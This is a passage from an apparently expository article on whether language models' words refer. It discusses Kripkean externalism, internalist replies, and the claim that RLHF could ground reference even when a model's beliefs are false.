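Saul Kripke, the philosopher whose work inspired this kind of externalism, also required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag leaves open that language models might have such intentions, or that Kripke might have been wrong to require them. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, respond to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position. Internalists look for meaning in the speaker's own mind, so for them a chain of other people's uses can't fully explain what a speaker's words mean.

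To solve the oxygen problem, the argument from RLHF may need some of what Mandelkern and Linzen say about inheritance, because a reward for truth seems to pass on a reference that the word already had. For example, a model that earns a reward for saying that water boils at 100 °C is learning something that, at normal pressure, is true of H₂O but not of oxygen, which boils at −183 °C. But the rater marks the answer correct because "water" already refers to water in the rater's English.

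### Referring to something and being wrong about it

Even if the argument from RLHF succeeds completely, a model could refer to the Great Wall while being wrong about its length, its age and whether anyone can see it from the Moon. The 2023 paper says explicitly that the system's accuracy is irrelevant and that only the presence of a worldly function matters. Similarly, the animal that flees from every rustle refers to predators, and Luke refers to Peano although the one thing he believes about him is false.

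Training could even supply reference without improving the world model. A base model might already have an internal map of China that helps it answer questions correctly. If RLHF rewards true answers, and the map survives because it contributes to them, then on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account the map may now have the function of tracking where things are in China, and so refer to them, even if the map itself hasn't changed.
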